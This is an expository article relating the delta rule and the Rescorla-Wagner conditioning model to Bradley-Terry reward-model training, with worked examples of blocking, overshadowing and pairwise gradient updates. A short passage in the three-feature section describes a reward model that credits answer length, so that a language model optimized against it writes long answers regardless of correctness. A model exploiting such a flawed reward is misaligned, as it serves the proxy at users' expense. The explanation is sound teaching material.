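# The delta rule, gradient descent and cue competition in Bradley-Terry reward models

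## Conditioning experiments, pairwise labels and reward models

The delta rule is a procedure for learning from prediction errors. It gives each input a weight, predicts by adding up the weights of the inputs that are present, and then changes each of those weights in proportion to the gap between the prediction and the outcome. The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff introduced it in 1960 for adaptive circuits, and it is also called the Widrow-Hoff rule or the least-mean-squares rule. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a theory of how animals learn that one event signals another. Siegel and Allan (1996) point out in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model* that the Rescorla-Wagner equation is mathematically the same as the delta rule.

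In psychology, a cue is any stimulus that may predict an outcome. Under the delta rule, cues that appear together share a single prediction error, so what an animal learns about one depends on which others are present. Psychologists call this cue competition.

A learning rule related to the delta rule is now used to train reward models, the networks that score a language model's responses during its training. A reward model learns from judgements about which of two responses is better. A response can be accurate, long and polite at once, and these features might compete for credit much as lights and tones do in animal experiments, though how closely depends on the details of both kinds of learning.

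### Learning by pairing

On each trial of a conditioning experiment, the experimenter presents a cue that at first means nothing to the animal, such as a bell, and follows it with an outcome that matters to the animal, such as food. A dog salivates at the food from the start, and after enough trials it salivates at the bell alone. *Dynamic salience as a basis for behavioural meta-malleability* (Sosa and Treviño, 2026) describes a wild squirrel that has heard ripe fruit drop just before a meal and turns towards the same sound the next time. Experimenters measure associative strength, the learned weight from cue to outcome, by the vigour of the anticipatory response to the cue. Associative strength typically grows by smaller and smaller steps until it levels off.

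The traditional explanation of conditioning was that an animal learns to connect two events if they are paired often enough. Rescorla (1988), in *Pavlovian Conditioning*, found this account still in a 1987 textbook and thought it wrong in nearly every respect. By then the evidence against it was about twenty years old, and the best-known piece came from Leon Kamin's laboratory at McMaster University.

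### Kamin's blocking experiment

Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, worked with hungry rats that had learned to press a bar for food. While a rat was pressing, a cue (a noise, an overhead light, or both) came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second electric shock. A rat that fears the cue stops pressing when it appears, so Kamin measured fear with a suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the cue divided by the sum of those presses and the presses in the three minutes before it. A ratio of .50 means that the cue has no effect, and a ratio near zero means strong fear.

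In the first stage of the design, cue A (here the noise) precedes the shock. In the second stage, A and a new cue B (the light) appear together before the same shock. In the test, the experimenter presents B alone. A comparison group goes straight to the second stage, and another group does not see the light until the test.

| Group | First stage | Second stage | Ratio when tested with the light |
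|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | Noise, then shock (16 trials) | Noise and light, then shock (8 trials) | .45 |
| Compound only | None | Noise and light, then shock (8 trials) | .05 |
| Noise only | Noise, then shock (24 trials) | None | .44 |

Rats in the compound-only group feared the light intensely. The pretrained rats had received the same eight pairings of light and shock, yet they reacted to the light about as weakly as rats that had never seen it. Kamin called this blocking, meaning that an animal learns little about a new cue when a cue trained earlier already predicts the outcome.

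The companion paper, Kamin's *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, draws on work with more than 1,000 rats and shows that blocking did not depend on the particular cues. Light also blocked noise when their roles were reversed. Blocking increased with the amount of earlier training. Four pretraining trials with the noise, instead of sixteen, gave a ratio of .26, about halfway between full fear and none. Tripling the number of compound trials did not reduce blocking.

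This is hard to explain if learning depends only on pairing, since the two groups that saw the compound had the same pairings and differed only in what they could already predict from the noise. Rescorla describes a second result that supports the same conclusion. In one arrangement, shocks are equally likely whether or not a tone is sounding. In the other, the experimenter delivers only the shocks that fall during the tone. The number of tone-shock pairings is identical, but rats learn to fear the tone only in the second arrangement, where it carries information about the shock.

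Kamin first suspected that the pretrained rats never noticed the light. But of 153 rats that had learned to fear the noise, 106 showed less suppression when the light first joined it. Most had evidently noticed something new, which ruled out the simplest form of this explanation. Kamin then turned to the idea that an animal learns about a cue only when the outcome surprises it. In one test, Kamin raised the shock from 1 to 4 milliamperes when the light was added, and the blocking almost disappeared, with a ratio of .14. With the strong shock in both stages the ratio was .36, so the difference came from the change from the shock the rats had learned to expect after the noise, not from the shock's strength alone. Rescorla and Wagner later put surprise into an equation, in which the outcome minus the summed associative strength of all the cues present drives the change in each cue's strength.

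Two related effects, overshadowing and overexpectation, will matter later. Overshadowing occurs when two untrained cues appear together from the start and one gains less strength than it would alone, especially when the other is more salient, meaning easier to learn about. When Kamin paired the light with a much quieter noise, the rats afterwards feared the light (.03) and hardly reacted to the noise (.42), although rats could learn to fear the quiet noise on its own. Overexpectation occurs when two cues, each trained separately with the outcome, lose strength after they appear together with that same outcome, because their combined strength predicts a larger outcome than the one that occurs. Blaisdell, Denniston and Miller (2001) note that researchers first hailed this effect as a successful prediction of the Rescorla-Wagner model. The prediction is surprising because animals respond less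 to a cue after further pairings with the outcome.

Blocking is less reliable than its fame suggests. Maes and colleagues tried to reproduce it in 15 experiments with rats and mice and failed every time. Seraganian (2022) defends the effect in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*. In three of the experiments, the control animals showed no fear of the added cue, so there was no fear for blocking to reduce. In ten others, both cues were sounds, so learning about one could have spread to the other. The first objection seems decisive for those three experiments. The second is weaker, because Seraganian also cites work with pigeons in which one visual cue blocked another. The dispute is about how well the delta rule describes animals, and under what conditions. It does not affect what the rule does when a computer runs it, which anyone can check with arithmetic.

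### How developers make and use a reward model

Developers build reward models because many qualities they want from a language model are hard to write as a formula. Showing someone two answers and asking which is better is much easier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the basic procedure into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, and then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. This procedure is now one part of a longer process that includes training on tasks where software can check the answer, but it remains the main way to teach qualities that software cannot check.

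Each item of preference data consists of a prompt, two responses to it, and a label recording which response an annotator (a person or an AI system) preferred. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its final internal state into one number, called the score or reward. The model scores each response separately, and training pushes the preferred response's score above the other's.

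Once the reward model is trained, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. The annotators are no longer involved at this stage. The language model will tend to produce more of whatever the reward model has learned to score highly.

The reward model has to score responses that no annotator has seen. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) observes that even the training responses typically appear in only one comparison each, far too few to estimate a separate score for every response. The model therefore has to rely on features that responses share, which raises the problem of assigning credit among those features.

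### The Bradley-Terry probability and its loss

To learn from labels, a reward model needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, the probability that an annotator prefers the first is

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

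where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Only the difference between the rewards counts. Adding ten points to both leaves the probability where it was.

The logistic function turns any number, called the log-odds, into a probability between 0 and 1. If the first response has a 0.9 chance of winning, its odds are 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of 9, which is 2.197. A lead of 2.197 points therefore corresponds to a probability of 0.9, a lead of zero to 0.5, and a deficit of 2.197 to 0.1. The curve flattens towards its ends, so doubling the lead to 4.394 raises the probability only from 0.9 to about 0.988.

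Sun and colleagues explain why choices might be probabilistic, using one set of assumptions that leads to the Bradley-Terry formula. Every response has a fixed true value, each annotator judges it with some personal bias, and the difference between the biases for two responses follows a bell-shaped logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, a probability of 0.9 means that about one annotator in ten would choose the other response. Real annotators may not fit these assumptions, but Lambert calls the model a useful approximation that often works well.

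Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. In practice developers minimize the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all the pairs. For one pair the loss is

L = −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)

The loss is 0.105 when the preferred response leads by 2.197 points, 0.693 when the scores are equal, and 2.303 when the preferred response trails by 2.197 points. Compared with equal scores, a confident mistake therefore raises the loss far more than a confident correct ranking lowers it.

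Gradient descent is the standard way to reduce such a loss. The gradient has one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The algorithm moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction, computes the gradient again, and repeats. A number called the learning rate sets the size of the steps. The delta rule is also a form of gradient descent, applied to a squared prediction error instead of a logistic loss, and this shared method connects conditioning theory to reward modelling.

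### A reward with three features

In a real reward model the features lie buried in a large network, and it is difficult to see which of them earned a given score. A much simpler model makes the credit visible. Let the reward be a weighted sum of three features of a response, its accuracy A, its length B and its politeness C:

r = w_A A + w_B B + w_C C

Here A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, B is the length in hundreds of words, and C runs from 0 to 1. The features correspond to cues, and the weights to associative strengths. In the animal experiments, a rat meets one set of cues and then an outcome, whereas the reward model gets two sets of features and a label marking which set was preferred. The loss uses the feature difference d, which is the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. Training the linear model then amounts to ordinary logistic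 regression on these differences, as Sun and colleagues explain.

A user asks why a loaf of bread failed to rise. One response gives the right cause in 300 words, the other gives a wrong cause in 100 words, and they are equally polite. The annotator prefers the first, so d is 1 for accuracy, 2 for length and 0 for politeness. Many sets of weights explain this choice equally well. The table compares three of them and adds a second pair, in which the correct answer has 100 words and the wrong answer has 300.

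| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Probability for the correct answer when it is longer | Probability for the correct answer when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1.1 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The three reward models are indistinguishable on the first pair. On the second, one scores the correct answer much higher, one scores the two answers about equally, and one scores the wrong answer much higher because it is longer. A language model optimized against the third would learn to write long answers, whether or not they were correct.

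The label alone doesn't show whether the annotator chose the answer for its accuracy or its length, because it records the choice without the reason. Other comparisons may help if some of them pair a short, accurate answer with a long, less accurate one. But if accurate answers in the training data are usually long, the two features mostly occur together, like the noise and the light. Which feature then gets credit for the annotator's choice?

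## The Rescorla-Wagner model as least-squares learning

The delta rule divides credit among cues by finding the set of weights with the smallest average squared error. If several sets do equally well, the result depends on the initial weights and each weight's learning rate. Reward models use a different loss, but squared error is easier to calculate with, and the Rescorla-Wagner account of blocking, overshadowing and overexpectation depends on it.

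### Two equations that match

Rescorla and Wagner's equation gives the change in a cue's associative strength on one trial. For a cue A that is present on the trial, the change is

ΔV_A = α_A β (λ − V_total)

V_A is the cue's associative strength and ΔV_A is the change in it. V_total is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, which represents how much of the outcome the animal expects. λ is the greatest strength that the outcome can support. It is higher for a stronger shock, and zero when no outcome occurs. The two learning rates are α_A, which is the cue's salience, and β, which depends on the outcome. The strength of an absent cue does not change.

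Suppose there is only one cue, the product of the two learning rates is 0.2, and λ is 1. The cue's strength rises by 0.2 on the first trial, by 0.16 on the second (0.2 times the remaining 0.8) and by 0.128 on the third. If the outcome then stops occurring, λ becomes zero and the strength falls by a fifth on every trial.

Twelve years before the Rescorla-Wagner model, *Adaptive Switching Circuits* (Widrow and Hoff, 1960) described Adaline, a circuit about the size of a lunch pail, built to learn to sort patterns. An operator used sixteen switches to enter a crude letter on a four-by-four grid, set another switch to the correct answer, and read the error from a meter. The operator then turned seventeen knobs, one for each grid switch and one for a constant, all by the same amount and each in the direction that reduced the error. When the error reached zero, the operator entered the next pattern.

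The rule behind this routine comes from the squared error of a linear prediction. Let x₁, x₂ and so on be the inputs, w₁, w₂ and so on their weights, and y the correct answer, or target. The prediction is

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and the squared error is (y − ŷ)². If the weight w_i increases slightly, the squared error changes at the rate −2(y − ŷ)x_i. Gradient descent moves the weight in the opposite direction, so

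Δw_i = η (y − ŷ) x_i

where the learning rate η has absorbed the factor of 2. Widrow and Lehr (1990), in *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks*, recall that the rule had existed for several months as a way of correcting errors before its inventors discovered that it was also gradient descent on the mean squared error. Only then did they name it "least mean squares".

The two equations correspond term by term:

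| Rescorla-Wagner model | Delta rule |
|---|---|
| Associative strength, V_i | Weight, w_i |
| Cue present or absent | Input x_i equal to 1 or 0 |
| λ if the outcome occurs, 0 if it does not | Target, y |
| Summed strength of the cues present, V_total | Prediction, ŷ |
| Salience times the outcome's learning rate, α_i β | Learning rate, η |

*Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence* (Barto and Sutton, 1981) set out this correspondence and remarked that few people had realized it. The engineers had studied whether the weights converge but had not discussed competition between inputs, a side effect of their method. Rescorla and Wagner had chosen their equation because it reproduced that competition.

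The delta rule matches the Rescorla-Wagner model when an absent cue is coded as 0, because its weight then stays the same. Adaline used −1, so every weight changed on every trial. Widrow and Lehr prefer this coding because learning tends to be faster. However, it moves the weights of absent inputs in the opposite direction to those of present inputs, so Adaline did not exactly match the Rescorla-Wagner model even though it used the delta rule.

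Some recent language models also use this update while reading a text, separately from the gradient descent that trained them. Attention lets a language model use information from earlier in a text. In a variant called delta-rule attention, the model keeps a table of weights S. Each new word supplies a list of inputs k and a list of targets v, and the model adds β(v − Sk)kᵀ to S. Here Sk is the prediction and v − Sk is the error. Multiplying by kᵀ changes each weight in proportion to its input, so the weights for each target follow the delta rule.

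### Salience and the scale of a feature

The ordinary delta rule has one learning rate for all the weights, whereas the Rescorla-Wagner model multiplies the learning rate for each cue by that cue's salience, α_i. Rescaling the inputs and weights removes this difference. If we multiply each input by √α_i and divide its weight by √α_i, the prediction stays the same. Gradient descent with learning rate β then changes the rescaled weight by β√α_i x_i(y − ŷ). Converting back to the original units multiplies this by √α_i, which gives the Rescorla-Wagner change, α_i β x_i(y − ŷ).

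A feature measured in larger numbers therefore behaves like a more salient cue. Suppose that annotators rated answers with numbers instead of comparing them, and that the 300-word correct answer about the bread got a rating of 1. Its accuracy is 1, its length in hundreds of words is 3, and, for simplicity, its politeness is 0. Both weights start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. The error is 1, so the weight on accuracy rises by 0.1 and the weight on length by 0.3. The new prediction is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1, which matches the rating, so learning stops. Length contributes 0.9 of the predicted rating and accuracy 0.1.

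If the developer had measured length in thousands of words, its value would have been 0.3. Training until the prediction was correct would have given accuracy a contribution of about 0.92 and length about 0.08. The answer and its rating are the same in both cases.

The outcome's learning rate β can also vary. Gluck and Bower (1988), in *From Conditioning to Category Learning*, note that psychologists generally assume a higher rate for trials with the outcome than for trials without it, although most of the model's predictions do not depend on this. Unequal rates turn least squares into weighted least squares, which gives more weight to errors on trials with the higher rate. If a single cue precedes the outcome half the time, its strength settles around 0.5 with equal rates. If the rate is twice as high on trials with the outcome, the strength settles around 0.67, because an error of the same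 size changes it twice as much on those trials.

### Where the weights settle

On any one trial, the delta rule may raise or lower a weight. Over many trials, a weight stops drifting when its increases and decreases cancel on average. For every input i, this requires

average of x_i (y − ŷ) = 0

Statisticians call these conditions the normal equations, and any weights that satisfy them are a least-squares solution. In matrix form they are Rw = p, where R holds the average product of each pair of inputs and p holds the average product of each input with the target. If R has an inverse, there is exactly one solution, w = R⁻¹p. Widrow and Lehr describe the mean squared error as a bowl with this solution at the bottom. If the learning rate is small enough, the weights approach this solution on average, though they keep fluctuating around it when outcomes are unpredictable. David Danks gave a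 general treatment of such equilibria for the Rescorla-Wagner model in 2003.

At the solution, each weight is a partial regression coefficient, which is the change in the predicted outcome when one feature increases by one unit and the others stay fixed. This can differ a great deal from how often the outcome follows a cue. For example, an experiment might have 50 trials with A alone, 50 with B alone and 50 with both, where the outcome follows A alone 60% of the time, B alone 40% of the time, and the pair every time. The outcome then occurs on 80% of all trials with A and 70% of all trials with B, but the weights are 0.6 and 0.4 because each weight measures only what its cue adds to the other.

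Barto and Sutton simulated a similar case with an adaptive unit that follows the Rescorla-Wagner equation when all the cues in a trial start together. They alternated trials in which cue A preceded an outcome of size 0.4 with trials in which A and B together preceded an outcome of size 0.6. The weights stabilized at 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B.

In another simulation, cue A preceded every outcome and cue B accompanied A on only three-quarters of those trials. A ended with all the associative strength and B with none, even though B began with all of it and could have been expected to block A. On trials without B, the outcome was underpredicted and only A was present, so only A gained strength. On the next trial with both cues, the prediction was too high and both lost some strength. This continued until A alone predicted the outcome correctly.

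The starting weights affect the final result when the later trials always present the two cues together. In that case R has no inverse, and any two weights that add up to the outcome satisfy the normal equations. A later section covers the general case.

### Blocking, overshadowing and overexpectation in numbers

In each case below, the outcome has size 1, and A and B appear together until their strengths stop changing.

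| Effect | Saliences of A and B | Strengths before | First error | Strengths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Any | 1 and 0 | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Overshadowing, equal cues | Equal | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Overshadowing, unequal cues | 0.5 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 | 1 | 0.714 and 0.286 |
| Overexpectation | Equal | 1 and 1 | −1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

In blocking, A already predicts the whole outcome, so the error is zero and neither cue's strength changes, however many compound trials follow. This agrees with Kamin's finding that tripling the compound trials did not reduce blocking. The model also explains why a short first stage blocks less. If A has only reached 0.6 when B is added, the remaining error is 0.4. Cues of equal salience each gain 0.2, so A finishes at 0.8 and B at 0.2. A stronger shock in the second stage raises λ and creates a new error. If λ rises from 1 to 1.5, each cue gains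 0.25, and B is no longer fully blocked.

The overshadowing numbers follow because both cues learn from the same error. With saliences of 0.5 and 0.2, A always gains two and a half times as much as B. Both start at zero, so their totals keep this ratio until they add up to 1, which gives A 0.5/0.7 = 0.714 and B 0.2/0.7 = 0.286. Either cue trained alone would eventually reach 1, and low salience would only slow its learning. In a compound, low salience permanently reduces a cue's share, because learning stops when the shared error reaches zero and the faster cue has gained more by then.

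Overexpectation reverses the sign of the error. Each cue has a strength of 1 from its separate training, so together they predict a reward of 2. The actual reward is only 1, so both cues lose strength until their strengths add up to 1. *Learning to predict*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, compares this to a barista who regularly gets a dollar from each of two customers. When they come in together and leave one dollar between them, the barista expects less from both.

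The more salient cue loses more here because higher salience makes a cue's strength change faster in both directions. With saliences of 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, A falls from 1 to 0.286 and B only to 0.714, the reverse of their shares in overshadowing.

The result also depends on whether the single-cue trials continue. If trials with A alone, B alone and the pair are equally common and mixed together, all with an outcome of 1, no weights can fit all three. The least-squares solution gives each cue a weight of two-thirds, which predicts too little for either cue alone (0.67) and too much for the pair (1.33).

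### The context as a cue

Rescorla's rats did not learn to fear a tone if shocks were equally common without it. The model could not explain this if the tone were its only cue, because shocks in the tone's absence could not affect the tone's strength. Rescorla and Wagner therefore counted the experimental box itself as a cue that is always present.

Suppose a session is divided into equal intervals. A shock occurs in 40% of the intervals with a tone, and we vary how often shocks occur in the intervals without one. If the learning rate is the same for intervals with and without shocks, the strengths settle at the following values.

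| Shocks without the tone | Strength of the context | Strength of the tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.4 |
| 40% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | −0.4 |

In the middle row, the context gains strength from the shocks that occur without the tone. It comes to predict a 40% chance of shock at any time, which is also the chance during the tone, so on average there is no error left to change the tone's strength. Early in training the tone gains some strength because nothing predicts the shocks yet, but it loses this as the context's strength grows. The context blocks the tone much as the noise blocked the light in Kamin's experiment.

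The tone's final strength is the probability of shock with the tone minus the probability without it, a difference psychologists call the contingency between tone and shock. The context is the regression intercept, a constant added to every prediction. A cue can also have negative strength, as in the last row, where the tone signals that shocks are less likely than usual. Psychologists call such a cue a conditioned inhibitor.

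### A test with human learners

Gluck and Bower asked whether people learn in this way too. They showed nineteen students the charts of 250 invented patients, one at a time. Each chart listed up to four symptoms, such as puffy eyes or a bloody nose, and the student chose between two fictitious diseases and then learned the right answer. One disease was three times as common as the other. The symptoms were imperfect clues:

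| Symptom | Chance in the rare disease | Chance in the common disease |
|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 20% |
| Second | 40% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 40% |
| Fourth | 20% | 60% |

Among 1,000 patients, about 250 have the rare disease, and 150 of those have the first symptom. The other 750 have the common disease, and 150 of those also have the symptom. A patient with this symptom is therefore equally likely to have either disease, and a student who only counted cases would give the rare disease a probability of 0.5.

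The delta rule instead gives equilibrium weights of 0.43, −0.04, −0.31 and −0.77 for the four symptoms, where positive numbers favour the rare disease. When the first symptom appeared in a patient with the common disease, other symptoms that pointed to that disease were usually present too, and the rule assigned them much of the credit. Patients with the rare disease had those other symptoms less often, so the rule assigned more of the credit to the first symptom. After training, the students estimated the probability of the rare disease given the first symptom at 0.67 on average, significantly above 0.5.

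Another possible explanation is that the students answered a question about patients with only the first symptom, instead of about everyone with it. Patients with only that symptom really did have a 0.67 chance of having the rare disease. Gluck and Bower found that this explanation did not fit the results for the other symptoms. For example, students chose the rare disease for 25% of patients who had only the second symptom, but estimated the disease's probability at 0.46 when asked about that symptom in general.

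The second experiment tested competition more directly. Gluck and Bower recruited 34 new students and made the second symptom a strong sign of the rare disease (90% against 10%) and the third an equally strong sign of the common one. The first symptom was still equally likely to come with either disease. If people learn about each symptom separately, their estimates for the first symptom should not change. Under the delta rule, its weight falls from 0.43 to 0.18 because some of the credit goes to the second symptom. The students' estimate fell from 0.67 to 0.54. Their estimate for the fourth symptom also moved towards 0.5, from 0.24 to 0.34, as the delta rule predicted. Both changes were statistically significant, though not by a wide margin.

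A third experiment showed that how the features are coded matters. In it, 36 students saw patients who always had four symptoms, because each absent symptom was replaced by its opposite, such as constipation in place of diarrhea. If one input codes each pair as +1 or −1, the model's estimates for opposite symptoms must add up to 1. The students' estimates did not, and a version with eight separate inputs, each 1 or 0, fitted them better.

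In Gluck and Bower's first experiment, students' diagnoses of complete patients correlated 0.94 with the delta rule's predictions, but 0.99 with the actual frequencies of the diseases for each combination of symptoms. Someone who memorized whole combinations would have chosen in much the same way, so only the questions about single symptoms distinguished the theories. The model needs a context cue to explain Rescorla's rats, but adding one to the model of the first experiment made its predictions of the students' estimates about twice as inaccurate. The results support competition between cues in human judgement, but they do not establish that one version of the model fits both rats and people.

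### Results the model does not predict

The model also has well-known failures in describing animal learning. If an experimenter presents a tone many times on its own before pairing it with food, the animal learns about the tone more slowly. The model does not predict this effect, called latent inhibition. When the tone is presented alone, it has zero strength and no food arrives, so the error is zero and the tone's strength does not change.

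Conditioned inhibitors cause another problem for the model. Suppose a tone has a strength of −0.4 and the experimenter presents it repeatedly with no shock, in a setting that has no strength of its own. The model predicts −0.4, the outcome is 0, and the positive error should bring the tone's strength back to zero. Barto and Sutton report that experiments have repeatedly failed to find this change. They also point out that real learning curves usually start slowly and then speed up, whereas the model's first step is always the largest.

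A third failure involves the order of training. In backward blocking, the experimenter first pairs A and B together with the outcome and then pairs A alone with it. *Learning to predict* describes how the animal's response to B weakens in the second stage, even though B is absent. In the Rescorla-Wagner model, equally salient cues reach 0.5 each in the first stage. A then rises to 1, but B stays at 0.5 because the model does not update absent cues.

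But least squares applied to both stages at once would give A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 0, much as the animals' behaviour suggests. The failure comes from learning one trial at a time, not from the squared error. *Learning to predict* describes a Bayesian version of the model that corrects it by also tracking how uncertain the weights are and how those uncertainties are related. After the first stage, there is good evidence that the two weights add up to 1, but little evidence about how to divide them. Evidence for a larger weight on A then lowers the weight of B. The ordinary delta rule would reach the same weights if the two kinds of trial were mixed, as in Barto and Sutton's simulation.

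The model also leaves out time within a trial. Sutton and Barto (1987) note in *A Temporal-Difference Model of Classical Conditioning* that it makes no prediction about how the interval between cue and outcome affects learning, although the effect in animals is strong. They proposed a rule that updates the weights from moment to moment.

Miller, Barnet and Grahame reviewed the model's successes and failures in *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner Model* (1995). By then, researchers were treating agreement with the model as a point in favour of their own network models, many of which agreed with it because they had the delta rule built in. Miller and colleagues objected that a model with so many failures cannot serve as a standard for others. Given those failures, proving that the two algorithms are mathematically equivalent does not show that animals use either of them, which is a question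 for experiments. A reward model's learning rule does not have to be inferred from behaviour, because the developer chooses it.

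## How Bradley-Terry training updates weights, and why shared features cancel

Each update to a reward model's weights uses the differences between the two responses as inputs. The prediction error is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice. Most features that the two responses share therefore cancel, and the labels give no information about how much the canceled features are worth.

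### From the loss to the update

In the linear model with weights on accuracy, length and politeness, the preferred response leads the rejected one by

w·d = w_A d_A + w_B d_B + w_C d_C

and the loss for the pair is −log σ(w·d). Its gradient is a product of three rates of change. The loss changes with σ at the rate −1/σ, σ changes with the lead at the rate σ(1 − σ), and the lead changes with the weight w_i at the rate d_i. The 1/σ cancels one σ, which leaves −(1 − σ(w·d))d_i, so gradient descent gives the update

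Δw_i = η (1 − σ(w·d)) d_i

This update has the form of the delta rule, Δw_i = η(y − ŷ)x_i. The input is the feature difference d, the prediction is σ(w·d), and the target is always 1, because d is always the preferred response's features minus the rejected response's. The only difference from the Rescorla-Wagner model is that the weighted sum passes through the logistic function before being compared with the target.

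In the pair of answers about the bread, d is 1 for accuracy, 2 for length and 0 for politeness. If all the weights start at zero, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the error is 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on accuracy rises by 0.05 and the weight on length by 0.10. The correct answer now leads by 0.05 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 0.25 points, which raises its probability to 0.56. If the same pair comes up again, the error is 0.44 and both weights rise by a little less. The error, 1 − σ(w·d), is the same for every feature in the pair, so a feature that already gives the preferred response a large lead reduces the change in all the weights.

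A feature found only in the rejected response has a difference of −1. Suppose a correct but blunt answer beats a wrong but polite one of the same length. Then d is 1 for accuracy and −1 for politeness, and from zero weights the update adds 0.05 to accuracy and subtracts 0.05 from politeness. The basic Rescorla-Wagner model has no equivalent, because a positive error in that model strengthens every cue that is present. Pairwise training lowers the weight of any feature found only in the rejected response, even if the annotator likes politeness but cares more about accuracy. Pairs in which both answers are correct and only one is polite would correct the weight.

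The update also depends on the loss. Training the same logistic output on half the squared error, (1 − σ)²/2, would multiply the update by an extra factor of σ(1 − σ), the slope of the logistic function. With the log loss, also called cross-entropy, the 1/σ from differentiating the logarithm cancels the σ in this slope and leaves only the error, 1 − σ. The table gives the size of the update as a multiple of ηd.

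| Lead of the preferred response | Predicted probability | Update with cross-entropy | Update with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.394 | 0.012 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| −2.197 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 2.197 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.009 |

With squared error, a pair that the model ranks wrongly with high confidence hardly changes the weights, because the logistic function is nearly flat there. With cross-entropy, the same pair causes almost the largest possible update. This helps when the label is right, but a mislabelled pair causes the same large update.

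### Neural rewards and similar responses

A neural reward model has no list of named features, but its update has the same structure. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the gradient for a pair as the error multiplied by the difference between two reward gradients, one for each response. For a weight θ anywhere in the network, gradient descent gives

Δθ = η (1 − σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)) × (∂r_preferred/∂θ − ∂r_rejected/∂θ)

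In the linear model, the derivative of the reward with respect to w_A is A, so the bracket on the right is d_A. In a network, the derivatives depend on all the current weights, so the quantity corresponding to d changes during training. The final layer is a partial exception because it computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's last internal state. For its weights, the quantity corresponding to d is exactly the difference between the two internal states.

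Two pairs with the same error can therefore get updates of very different sizes. If two solutions to a programming problem are identical except for one fatal line, the model's internal states for them may be nearly the same, so the update is small even when the model prefers the wrong one. A refusal and a compliant answer to a dangerous request look quite different, so they produce a large update. Xie and colleagues grouped pairs by error and found that, within each group, the gradient grew with the distance between the internal states. On RewardBench, a collection of preference pairs for testing reward models, the reasoning pairs had the closest internal states and the smallest gradients.

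As a remedy, they divided each pair's loss by the distance between its two responses and multiplied it by the running average of that distance across pairs. In all four combinations of two small base models and two training sets, accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose by 3 to 8 percentage points, and average accuracy across the categories rose by 1 to 2 points. The gains were largest where the analysis predicted, which supports the analysis. But when they divided by the distance without multiplying by the running average, the model did worse than with the ordinary loss.

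Whether small updates for similar pairs are a problem depends on how long training lasts. In a linear model that describes the annotators correctly, a pair with a small difference carries little information about the weights, so it should have little influence on the maximum likelihood estimate. The small updates would do no harm if training continued until the weights settled. But Lambert notes that developers usually train reward models for only one pass through the data, to avoid overfitting. A distinction that appears only in similar pairs may then be only partly learned.

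Responses can also be similar in quality, in which case annotators find it hard to choose between them and their labels are less reliable. In a calculation by Sun and colleagues, roughly tripling the spread of quality among the responses to a prompt raises the expected share of correct labels from 67% to 84%. In an experiment, they used a separate reward model in place of annotators to score ten responses to each prompt, then built one training set from the two middle-ranked responses and another from the best and the worst. Reward models trained on the middle-ranked pairs often failed to improve the selection of responses. Pairs drawn at random from one language model, which is the usual practice, were about as close in score as the middle-ranked pairs.

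### What cancels and what does not

Both kinds of similarity make learning slower or noisier. When a feature is exactly equal in the two responses, the pair has no direct effect on that feature's weight in a linear model. Both answers about the bread were equally polite, so d_C is 0 and the update to w_C, which is η times the error times d_C, is also 0. The same would be true if both were equally rude. The weight still adds to each score, but by the same amount, so it does not affect the lead or the error. A cue in conditioning counts whenever it is present, whereas a feature equally present in both responses has the same effect as one absent from both.

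The same reasoning applies to any part of the score that depends only on the prompt. Suppose a reward model adds 10 points to every answer about baking and subtracts 5 from every answer about tax. If each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, these amounts cancel and do not affect the loss. Scores of 12 for an answer about bread and 3 for an answer about tax therefore do not show that the first answer is better.

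Statisticians face a simpler version of this problem when they rank competitors. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) codes each comparison as +1 for one item, −1 for the other and 0 for the rest. Only differences between scores count, so fixing the scores' values requires an extra condition, such as that they add up to zero. One condition is enough if chains of comparisons connect all the items. Comparisons within a prompt don't connect it to other prompts, so each prompt needs its own condition.

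A linear reward based only on accuracy, length and politeness still faces the difficulty, because leaving out a term for the prompt amounts to assuming that the term is zero. Labels that compare answers to the same prompt cannot test that assumption, but comparisons between answers to different prompts could. Sun and colleagues found that such comparisons improved the reward models, most of all when the answers to each prompt were alike. Their annotator was again a reward model, which can score any answer. A person may find it much harder to say whether an explanation of yeast is better than an explanation of tax relief.

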